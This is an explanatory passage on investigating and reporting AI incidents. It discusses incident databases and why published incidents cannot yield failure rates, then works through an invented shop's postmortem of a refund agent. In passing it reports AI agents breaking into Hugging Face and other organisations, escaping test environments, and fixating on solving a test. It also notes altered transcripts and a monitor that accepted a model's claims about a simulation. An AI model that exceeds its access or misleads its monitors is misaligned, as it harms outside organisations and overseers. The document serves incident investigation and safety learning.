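Engineers can also look for lessons in public collections of incidents. The largest for software is the VOID (Verica Open Incident Database), which the researcher Courtney Nash launched in 2021. By the end of 2022, it held almost 10,000 public reports from more than 600 organisations. Some are full postmortems, but others are brief status updates or news articles, which may record how long a service was down without explaining how engineers understood the problem. Nash's analysis found little relation between an incident's duration and its severity, so duration, the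 figure companies publish most readily, is a poor measure of harm.

Ezell and colleagues point out that AI incident databases also rely on voluntary, public information, which usually excludes sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold these records. In July, for example, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. But without the transcript, or at least a detailed account of it, a reader can't investigate why the agent acted as it did.

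Sidhu and colleagues also found that databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only actual harm as an incident. The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, although aviation has collected them confidentially for decades.

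An entry's label can be misleading. The OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) concerns a news article in which European officials warned that models had escaped from their test environments. The monitor's automatic explanation classifies it as a "hazard", meaning a possible future harm, because the article mentions no actual incidents. By then, agents had already broken into Hugging Face and several other organisations. The label may be right for the article, but anyone who counted this entry would be counting news coverage rather than an AI system's failure.

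### Why published incidents can't give failure rates

A company has to notice an incident before it can publish it, and then has to choose to publish. The number that outsiders see is therefore:

published incidents = all incidents × share detected × share of those published

Suppose one company has 100 incidents, detects 80 per cent of them and publishes half of those, so readers see 40. A second company has 400 incidents, detects 20 per cent and publishes a tenth of those, so readers see 8. The second company had four times as many incidents as the first but appears to have had a fifth as many.

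Companies can't assume they will detect incidents, even in large, closely watched services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. If an agent breaks into another company's system, its own developer's staff may not notice anything wrong.

A failure rate also requires a count of all the runs in which an incident could have happened, and incident databases don't have one. Twenty reported break-ins would be alarming if they came from 1,000 runs, and much less so if they came from a billion.

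Anthropic did publish such a count in July, but the rate depends on whether incidents or runs are counted. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Those incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation, so counting runs doubles the rate to about one in 23,500. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count because about 700 agents took part in what everyone calls one incident.

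The UK AI Security Institute found agents acting against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run, but the institute's agents weren't necessarily 1,900 times as dangerous, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access, used a different exercise and counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. Neither figure predicts what a model would do in ordinary use, where developers leave their safeguards on.

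Published incidents can't show which conditions are dangerous unless readers also know how common those conditions are in runs that went well. If 80 per cent of published break-ins involved agents that shared a login, but so did 80 per cent of harmless runs, the published cases would give no reason to think that sharing a login made a break-in more likely. To find out, an investigator would have to compare similar runs with and without a shared login, or test the difference in an experiment.

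Companies' reports would be much more useful for such comparisons if they included how many runs the company searched, how it chose them, what it counted as an incident and how many known cases its search would have missed. Anthropic supplied much of this for its own tests. Other developers could publish the same information even if they found nothing, so that readers could tell a company that had searched from one that had stayed silent.

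## Writing the report: a worked example

A report on a small incident can be thorough because one person has time to read all the evidence. The company, the people and every figure about the incident in the following example are invented.

An online kitchenware shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $150 without asking anyone. At 08:55 on March 3, the shop published a new refund policy, which the harness gave the agent at the start of each conversation. Over the next three hours, the agent paid 412 refunds, worth $38,000, to customers who hadn't sent anything back.

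### A bad summary

Suppose the shop's first summary was this:

> The model hallucinated, and an employee failed to notice. We are improving our monitoring.

The agent followed a sentence on the new page, "Approve refund requests made within 60 days of delivery." The editor meant that the shop would pay once the returned item arrived, but the agent paid immediately. This was not a hallucination, which is when a model makes up something that has no basis in its sources. A shop that calls it one may buy a better model and give it the same page. Blaming the model also leaves out the refund tool, which paid without checking whether a parcel had arrived.

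The clause about the employee is false. The duty manager noticed at 10:40 that refunds had doubled, but had a reason to expect a rise. Even if the manager had missed it, readers couldn't judge whether that was a failure without knowing what was on the manager's screen. The clause also blames one employee, as in Elish's crumple zone, and omits whoever allowed the agent to pay refunds on its own.

Nobody can check the promise to improve monitoring, because it has no measure, owner or date. Google has published a bad postmortem and a better one of a real outage, in which a bug in maintenance software wiped the disks of a whole class of machines worldwide. The bad version includes action items with phrases like "Improve" and "Make better", and a plan to "make humans less error-prone". Its only figure for the size of the problem is how long the outage lasted, and the shop's summary has no figures.

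### Three formats compared

The shop can take most of its headings from Google's sample postmortem. In their guide *Howie*, Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda prefer a story told from several people's viewpoints. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002) describes a third approach, in which investigators write up the facts separately from the analysis.

| | Google | Maguire and colleagues | NTSB |
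|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | One owner, with help from everyone involved | An investigator who took no part in the response | The board's staff |
| Form | Headed sections, with a timeline at the end | A narrative with several timelines | Public factual reports, internal analysis, then a final report |
| Repairs | An essential part of the report | A separate discussion, after the learning | Recommendations from the board |
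| A person's mistake | Described without blame | Described without blame or "should have" | Sometimes given as the probable cause |
| Speed | Within a week of the incident's end | Soon, with later additions | Public hearings four to eight months after the accident |

Hospital guidance supports Maguire and colleagues on who should write the report. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* advises investigators to interview the staff involved but keep them off the team. Staff who feel guilty may insist on excessive fixes or steer colleagues away from their own part in the event. The shop therefore has an engineer from another team write the report, and the people involved check the draft.

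Google calls a postmortem without action items ineffective, while Maguire and colleagues warn that people stop trying to understand the event once they start proposing fixes. The shop can address both concerns by discussing fixes only after the investigation and listing them in the same report.

The formats differ most in how they treat people's mistakes. The NTSB (2025) attributed the break-up of a small plane in a storm to a flight instructor's "improper decision to continue flight into a known area of thunderstorms". That may well be right, but a finding like this doesn't explain why continuing seemed acceptable to the instructor. The shop needs its staff to speak freely after the next incident, so it follows the other two formats on this point and borrows only the NTSB's separation of facts from analysis.

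### Impact

> On March 3, the support agent paid 412 refunds, worth $38,000, to customers who had not returned their items. The first came at 09:04, nine minutes after we published a new refund policy. An engineer switched off the agent's refund tool at 12:04. By March 17, 290 of the customers had sent their items back, so we would have owed them $26,700 anyway. The other 122 refunds, worth $11,300, are our likely loss. While the tool was off, about 540 other customers waited up to a day longer for money we owed them.

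This opening gives no cause, because the evidence for one comes later. It includes both sums because $38,000 measures how far the agent went wrong and $11,300 measures what the shop lost. The number of customers who waited, 540, is an estimate, but Google considers an informed estimate better than no figure.

The shop records under the heading "where we got lucky" that a warehouse clerk happened to ask about missing parcels. Five more hours at the same pace would have added about 690 refunds, worth about $63,000.

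### Timeline

| March 3 | What staff could see then | What the investigation found later |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | The policy editor publishes the new page after a colleague checks that customers will understand it. | The instruction to wait for the parcel has moved to a second page, which the harness does not load. |
| 09:00 | Marketing emails 40,000 customers about the longer return period. | The email brings more customers to the agent. |
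| 09:04 | Nothing unusual. | The agent pays the first wrong refund. |
| 10:40 | The duty manager sees refunds running at about twice the usual rate. | The agent has paid about 220 wrong refunds. |
| 11:50 | A warehouse clerk phones to ask why so many refunds have no parcel. | The agent has paid about 380 wrong refunds. |
| 12:04 | An engineer switches off the refund tool. | The total is 412. |

A reader who covers the right-hand column sees the morning roughly as the staff did. Google's sample postmortem does something similar in a single column by listing an arithmetic error at the minute someone found it, not when it was made. Maguire and colleagues suggest a separate timeline for each important participant, including false starts, so that the response doesn't seem to have gone straight from alert to repair. The shop's incident is simple enough to need only two columns.

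### Decisions as they looked at the time

> The duty manager saw about 260 refunds an hour instead of the usual 125. After the last two marketing emails, refunds had risen by 60 to 90 per cent. The dashboard did not show whether parcels had arrived. At 10:43 the manager wrote in the team chat: "Refunds up, as expected with the email. Will look again at noon." Switching off the tool would have delayed about 125 proper refunds an hour. The policy editor did not know that the agent used the page, and nothing on the editing screen mentioned it. In January, the head of customer service had allowed the agent to pay refunds of up to $150 without a person's approval. Customers were waiting three days for their money, and a check of 2,000 of the agent's refunds, all from before the policy change, had found six errors. Nobody asked how the agent would behave if the page changed, and no procedure required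 anyone to ask.

The duty manager's explanation didn't fully fit, because refunds had risen by 108 per cent, more than after either earlier email. The report gives the figures so that readers can decide how worrying this should have been at the time. It also covers the January decision, which the bad summary left out. An error rate of 0.3 per cent was good evidence of how reliably the agent worked with the old page, but it was almost no evidence of how reliably it would work with a new one.

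To reconstruct decisions like these, Maguire and colleagues recommend interviewing people who may feel blamed, so that the report states their view accurately. They suggest starting with general questions, such as how the person understood the situation when they joined the response, and letting the person talk roughly five times as much as the interviewer. The manager's chat message from that morning is still better evidence than the interview.

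### Contributing factors

The National Patient Safety Foundation asks for evidence or a rationale beside every contributing factor. The shop also labels how firmly the evidence supports each one, using Dubach's terms from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. "Confirmed" means that named evidence supports the claim, and "assessed" means that a named source has interpreted the evidence. "Unknown" means that the investigators have no answer, and "corrected" means that a later, dated statement has changed the claim.

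| Factor | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The page did not state when to pay. | Text of the page; resampling test | Confirmed for the conversation tested; assessed for the others |
| The harness did not load the page with the parcel rule. | Harness settings; saved transcripts | Absence confirmed; effect unknown |
| The refund tool paid without checking for a parcel. | Tool settings; payment log | Confirmed |
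| The dashboard did not count refunds without a parcel. | Saved copy of the dashboard; interview with the duty manager, who thinks that figure would have prompted a call | Absence confirmed; effect assessed |
| The model's supplier had updated the model the night before. | Supplier's notice | Update confirmed; effect unknown |

Most rows need two labels, one for the claim that a condition existed and one for the claim that it had an effect. Investigators can confirm from a settings file that a page was missing, but they need an experiment to learn whether its absence had an effect.

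### How to word uncertainty

Reassuring findings need the most careful wording. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software package that had shipped to users, but Dubach points out that this doesn't mean the agents lacked the power to change its code; they had in fact obtained that power. The shop should likewise distinguish "We found no card numbers in the transcripts we searched" from "The agent has no access to card numbers." The first depends on the quality of the search, and the second on the agent's permissions.

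A statement of doubt is more useful with a reason, because without one it could apply to almost anything. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" having missed altered transcripts, and explained that the alterations they found were obvious tests, while subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

Early notices can be just as precise. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model was behind the attack and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" its models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. It called its findings preliminary, but readers couldn't tell how much evidence "all" covered, and the August reports changed the account of the motive. The wording "in the transcripts we have read so far" would have held up better, especially if OpenAI had said how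 many it had read.

Investigators can also leave a question open in their main conclusion without being vague about the rest. In its report on a plane that came down on water, the NTSB gave the probable cause as a loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons". In the same conclusion, the board stated firmly that the impact was harder because the pilot hadn't extended the flaps.

### The resampling test

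> We picked one of the 412 conversations at random and restarted the agent from the customer's last message before the refund, 50 times with each wording, changing nothing else. With the old wording, which was on the page on March 3, the agent paid without a parcel in 31 of 50 reruns. With the new wording, "Accept the return, and pay only after the warehouse has scanned the parcel", it did so in 4 of 50.

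The error rate fell from 62 to 8 per cent, a drop of 54 percentage points. Given the sample sizes, the true drop is probably between about 39 and 69 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. The wording clearly affected what the agent did in this conversation.

The reruns used a conversation that went wrong, where the error may have been unusually likely, so the result might not apply to other conversations. The shop's logs allow a rough check. That morning, about 690 customers who had not returned a parcel asked the agent for a refund, and it paid 412 of them, or 60 per cent. This is close to the 62 per cent in the reruns, which suggests that the chosen conversation was fairly typical. Repeating the test on 20 conversations, including some that went right, would give stronger evidence.

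A refund tool that checked for parcels would have stopped all 31 errors regardless of the page's wording, so the wording wasn't the only cause. The test doesn't show whether the March 3 edit made things worse, because it didn't include the February page that the edit replaced. To find out, the shop needs another 50 reruns with the February page.

The new wording isn't a sufficient fix either. If the agent still made the error 8 per cent of the time, it would have issued about 55 wrong refunds that morning, worth about $5,100. The true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 19 per cent.

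### Corrective actions

| Strength | Action | Owner and date | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | The refund tool refuses to pay until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. | Payments lead, March 13 | 100 test refunds without a parcel must all fail each week; finance counts real cases for 90 days. |
| Intermediate | A separate program counts refunds without a parcel and suspends the tool at 20 in an hour. | Warehouse systems lead, March 20 | A mock surge each quarter must suspend the tool within ten minutes. |
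| Intermediate | The agent answers 200 stored conversations before any policy change goes live. | Agent team lead, March 27 | Testers submit a faulty edit each quarter, and the test must catch it. |
| Weaker | The page states when to pay. | Policy editor, done March 4 | The agent still made the error in 4 of 50 reruns. |
| Weaker | The editing screen warns that the agent uses the page. | Website lead, March 13 | In April, five editors must be able to name the pages the agent uses. |

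The strength labels follow the National Patient Safety Foundation, which wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It also wants each action to have a deadline and one owner with the authority to carry it out, because committee members can each end up waiting for someone else to act. The internal version would name the owners, while a public version could identify them only by role.

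Each check has to test whether the action worked, not only whether someone completed it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, distinguishes process measures, which confirm that staff carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether it was effective. In this example, the count of refunds without parcels is an outcome measure, while a record that the payments lead had installed the new rule would be only a process measure.

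The strongest action will delay refunds for customers whose goods arrived broken. About six customers an hour report this, and the shop refunds them without asking for a parcel. They will now have to wait for a person. The report should mention this delay, or someone may quietly remove the rule when complaints arrive.

The separate counter would have reached its limit within about ten minutes on March 3. It uses the warehouse's records, so a fault in the refund tool wouldn't disable both defences. Google warns against adding monitoring for one problem when a test could catch it earlier, which is a reason for testing with the stored conversations. If a faulty edit caused errors in only 2 per cent of conversations, a test of 200 conversations would reveal at least one error about 98 per cent of the time.

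The shop also considered having a second model approve each refund. The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks having two nurses calculate a dose independently above having one nurse check the other's calculation. A second model that reads the agent's reasoning would be like the checking nurse, and might accept the same misreading, as Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements about a simulation.

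### Gaps and rival explanations

> The harness did not save the policy text for 37 of the 412 conversations. We assume that the agent received the March 3 page, because all 37 began after we published it. We have no recording of the phone call at 11:50, so our account relies on the memories of the two people who spoke. The supplier has withdrawn the earlier version of the model, so we cannot rerun it.

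These entries show readers which conclusions might change. The 37 conversations hardly affect the main finding, but without the missing model, the shop can't fully rule out another explanation. The updated model had handled 310 refund requests before the new page went live and paid none of them wrongly, so the update alone didn't cause the errors, and the February page seems to have been safe. But the update may have made the model more likely to misread the new page, and the shop can't test that without the missing model.

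Another possibility is that customers discovered the weakness and exploited it. In that case, wrong refunds would probably have started slowly and increased as word spread. Instead, they began nine minutes after the edit and continued at a steady rate, and only 11 of the 412 customers asked to keep their items. The shop sets this explanation aside and includes the reasons in its report.

The NTSB (2025) did the same after a plane left its holding pattern and crashed. Its investigators ruled out an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft because tracking data showed that the plane had held its pattern for another eight miles. The board settled on a problem with the pitch trim, which helps hold the nose at a steady angle, but didn't claim to fully understand the problem, which was "not identified in the available evidence".

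### Who wrote it and who could change it

> The author is an engineer on the search team who took no part in the response and manages nobody mentioned here. The author interviewed seven people and read all 412 transcripts. A language model sorted the 278 conversations in which the agent did not pay, and the author checked 60 of these and would have sorted two differently. Only the company's lawyer could remove anything from the report, and only customers' details and the supplier's confidential terms. The lawyer removed one paragraph about the price of the model. The head of customer service read the draft and asked for the January waiting times, which the author added.

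The author read the 412 transcripts in about 14 hours, at two minutes each, so didn't need a model for the most important count. The model made two errors in 60 cases, which suggests about nine in all 278, so the report gives the total of 690 as approximate.

The report includes the note about the head of customer service because that manager made one of the decisions under review. The waiting times were relevant, but adding them also made the January decision look more reasonable. Readers who know where the waiting times came from can judge for themselves. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's comments had affected their tone and emphasis, but readers of the shop's report can see the actual change.

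### A dated log of corrections

The shop sent out a first notice on March 4 and the full report on March 9, then kept the report open for corrections.

| Date | Earlier text | Correction | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 431 wrong refunds | 412. The other 19 were for goods that arrived broken. | Finance |
| March 9 | The duty manager did not notice the rise. | The manager noticed at 10:40 and wrote about it at 10:43. | The duty manager, reading the draft |
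| March 17 | Likely loss of $38,000 | $11,300, because 290 customers returned their items. | Warehouse |

The public accounts of the July break-in show why a correction log is useful. Fortune reported that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post to clarify that the attackers hadn't compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Dubach describes a correction to the length of the attack. The recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems, but The Decoder had reported that all of the roughly 17,600 actions took place over two and a half days. Readers who saw the shorter figure could easily miss the correction unless Hugging Face listed it with a date.

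OpenAI handled its July 21 post better, putting dated updates above the original text and leaving that text in place. But the updates mostly add new facts, so readers have to work out which of the original sentences are still true.

The NTSB has a more formal system. Its public file on an accident includes corrections to the factual reports, the companies' proposed findings, and any petitions asking the board to reconsider. The shop could copy this by letting anyone mentioned in the report attach a signed disagreement.

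The March 9 correction removed the bad summary's claim that an employee had failed to notice. The duty manager caught the mistake because the author had shared the draft before publishing it, as Maguire and colleagues recommend. Coworkers who had read only the first notice could see in the log that the notice had wrongly criticized the manager.
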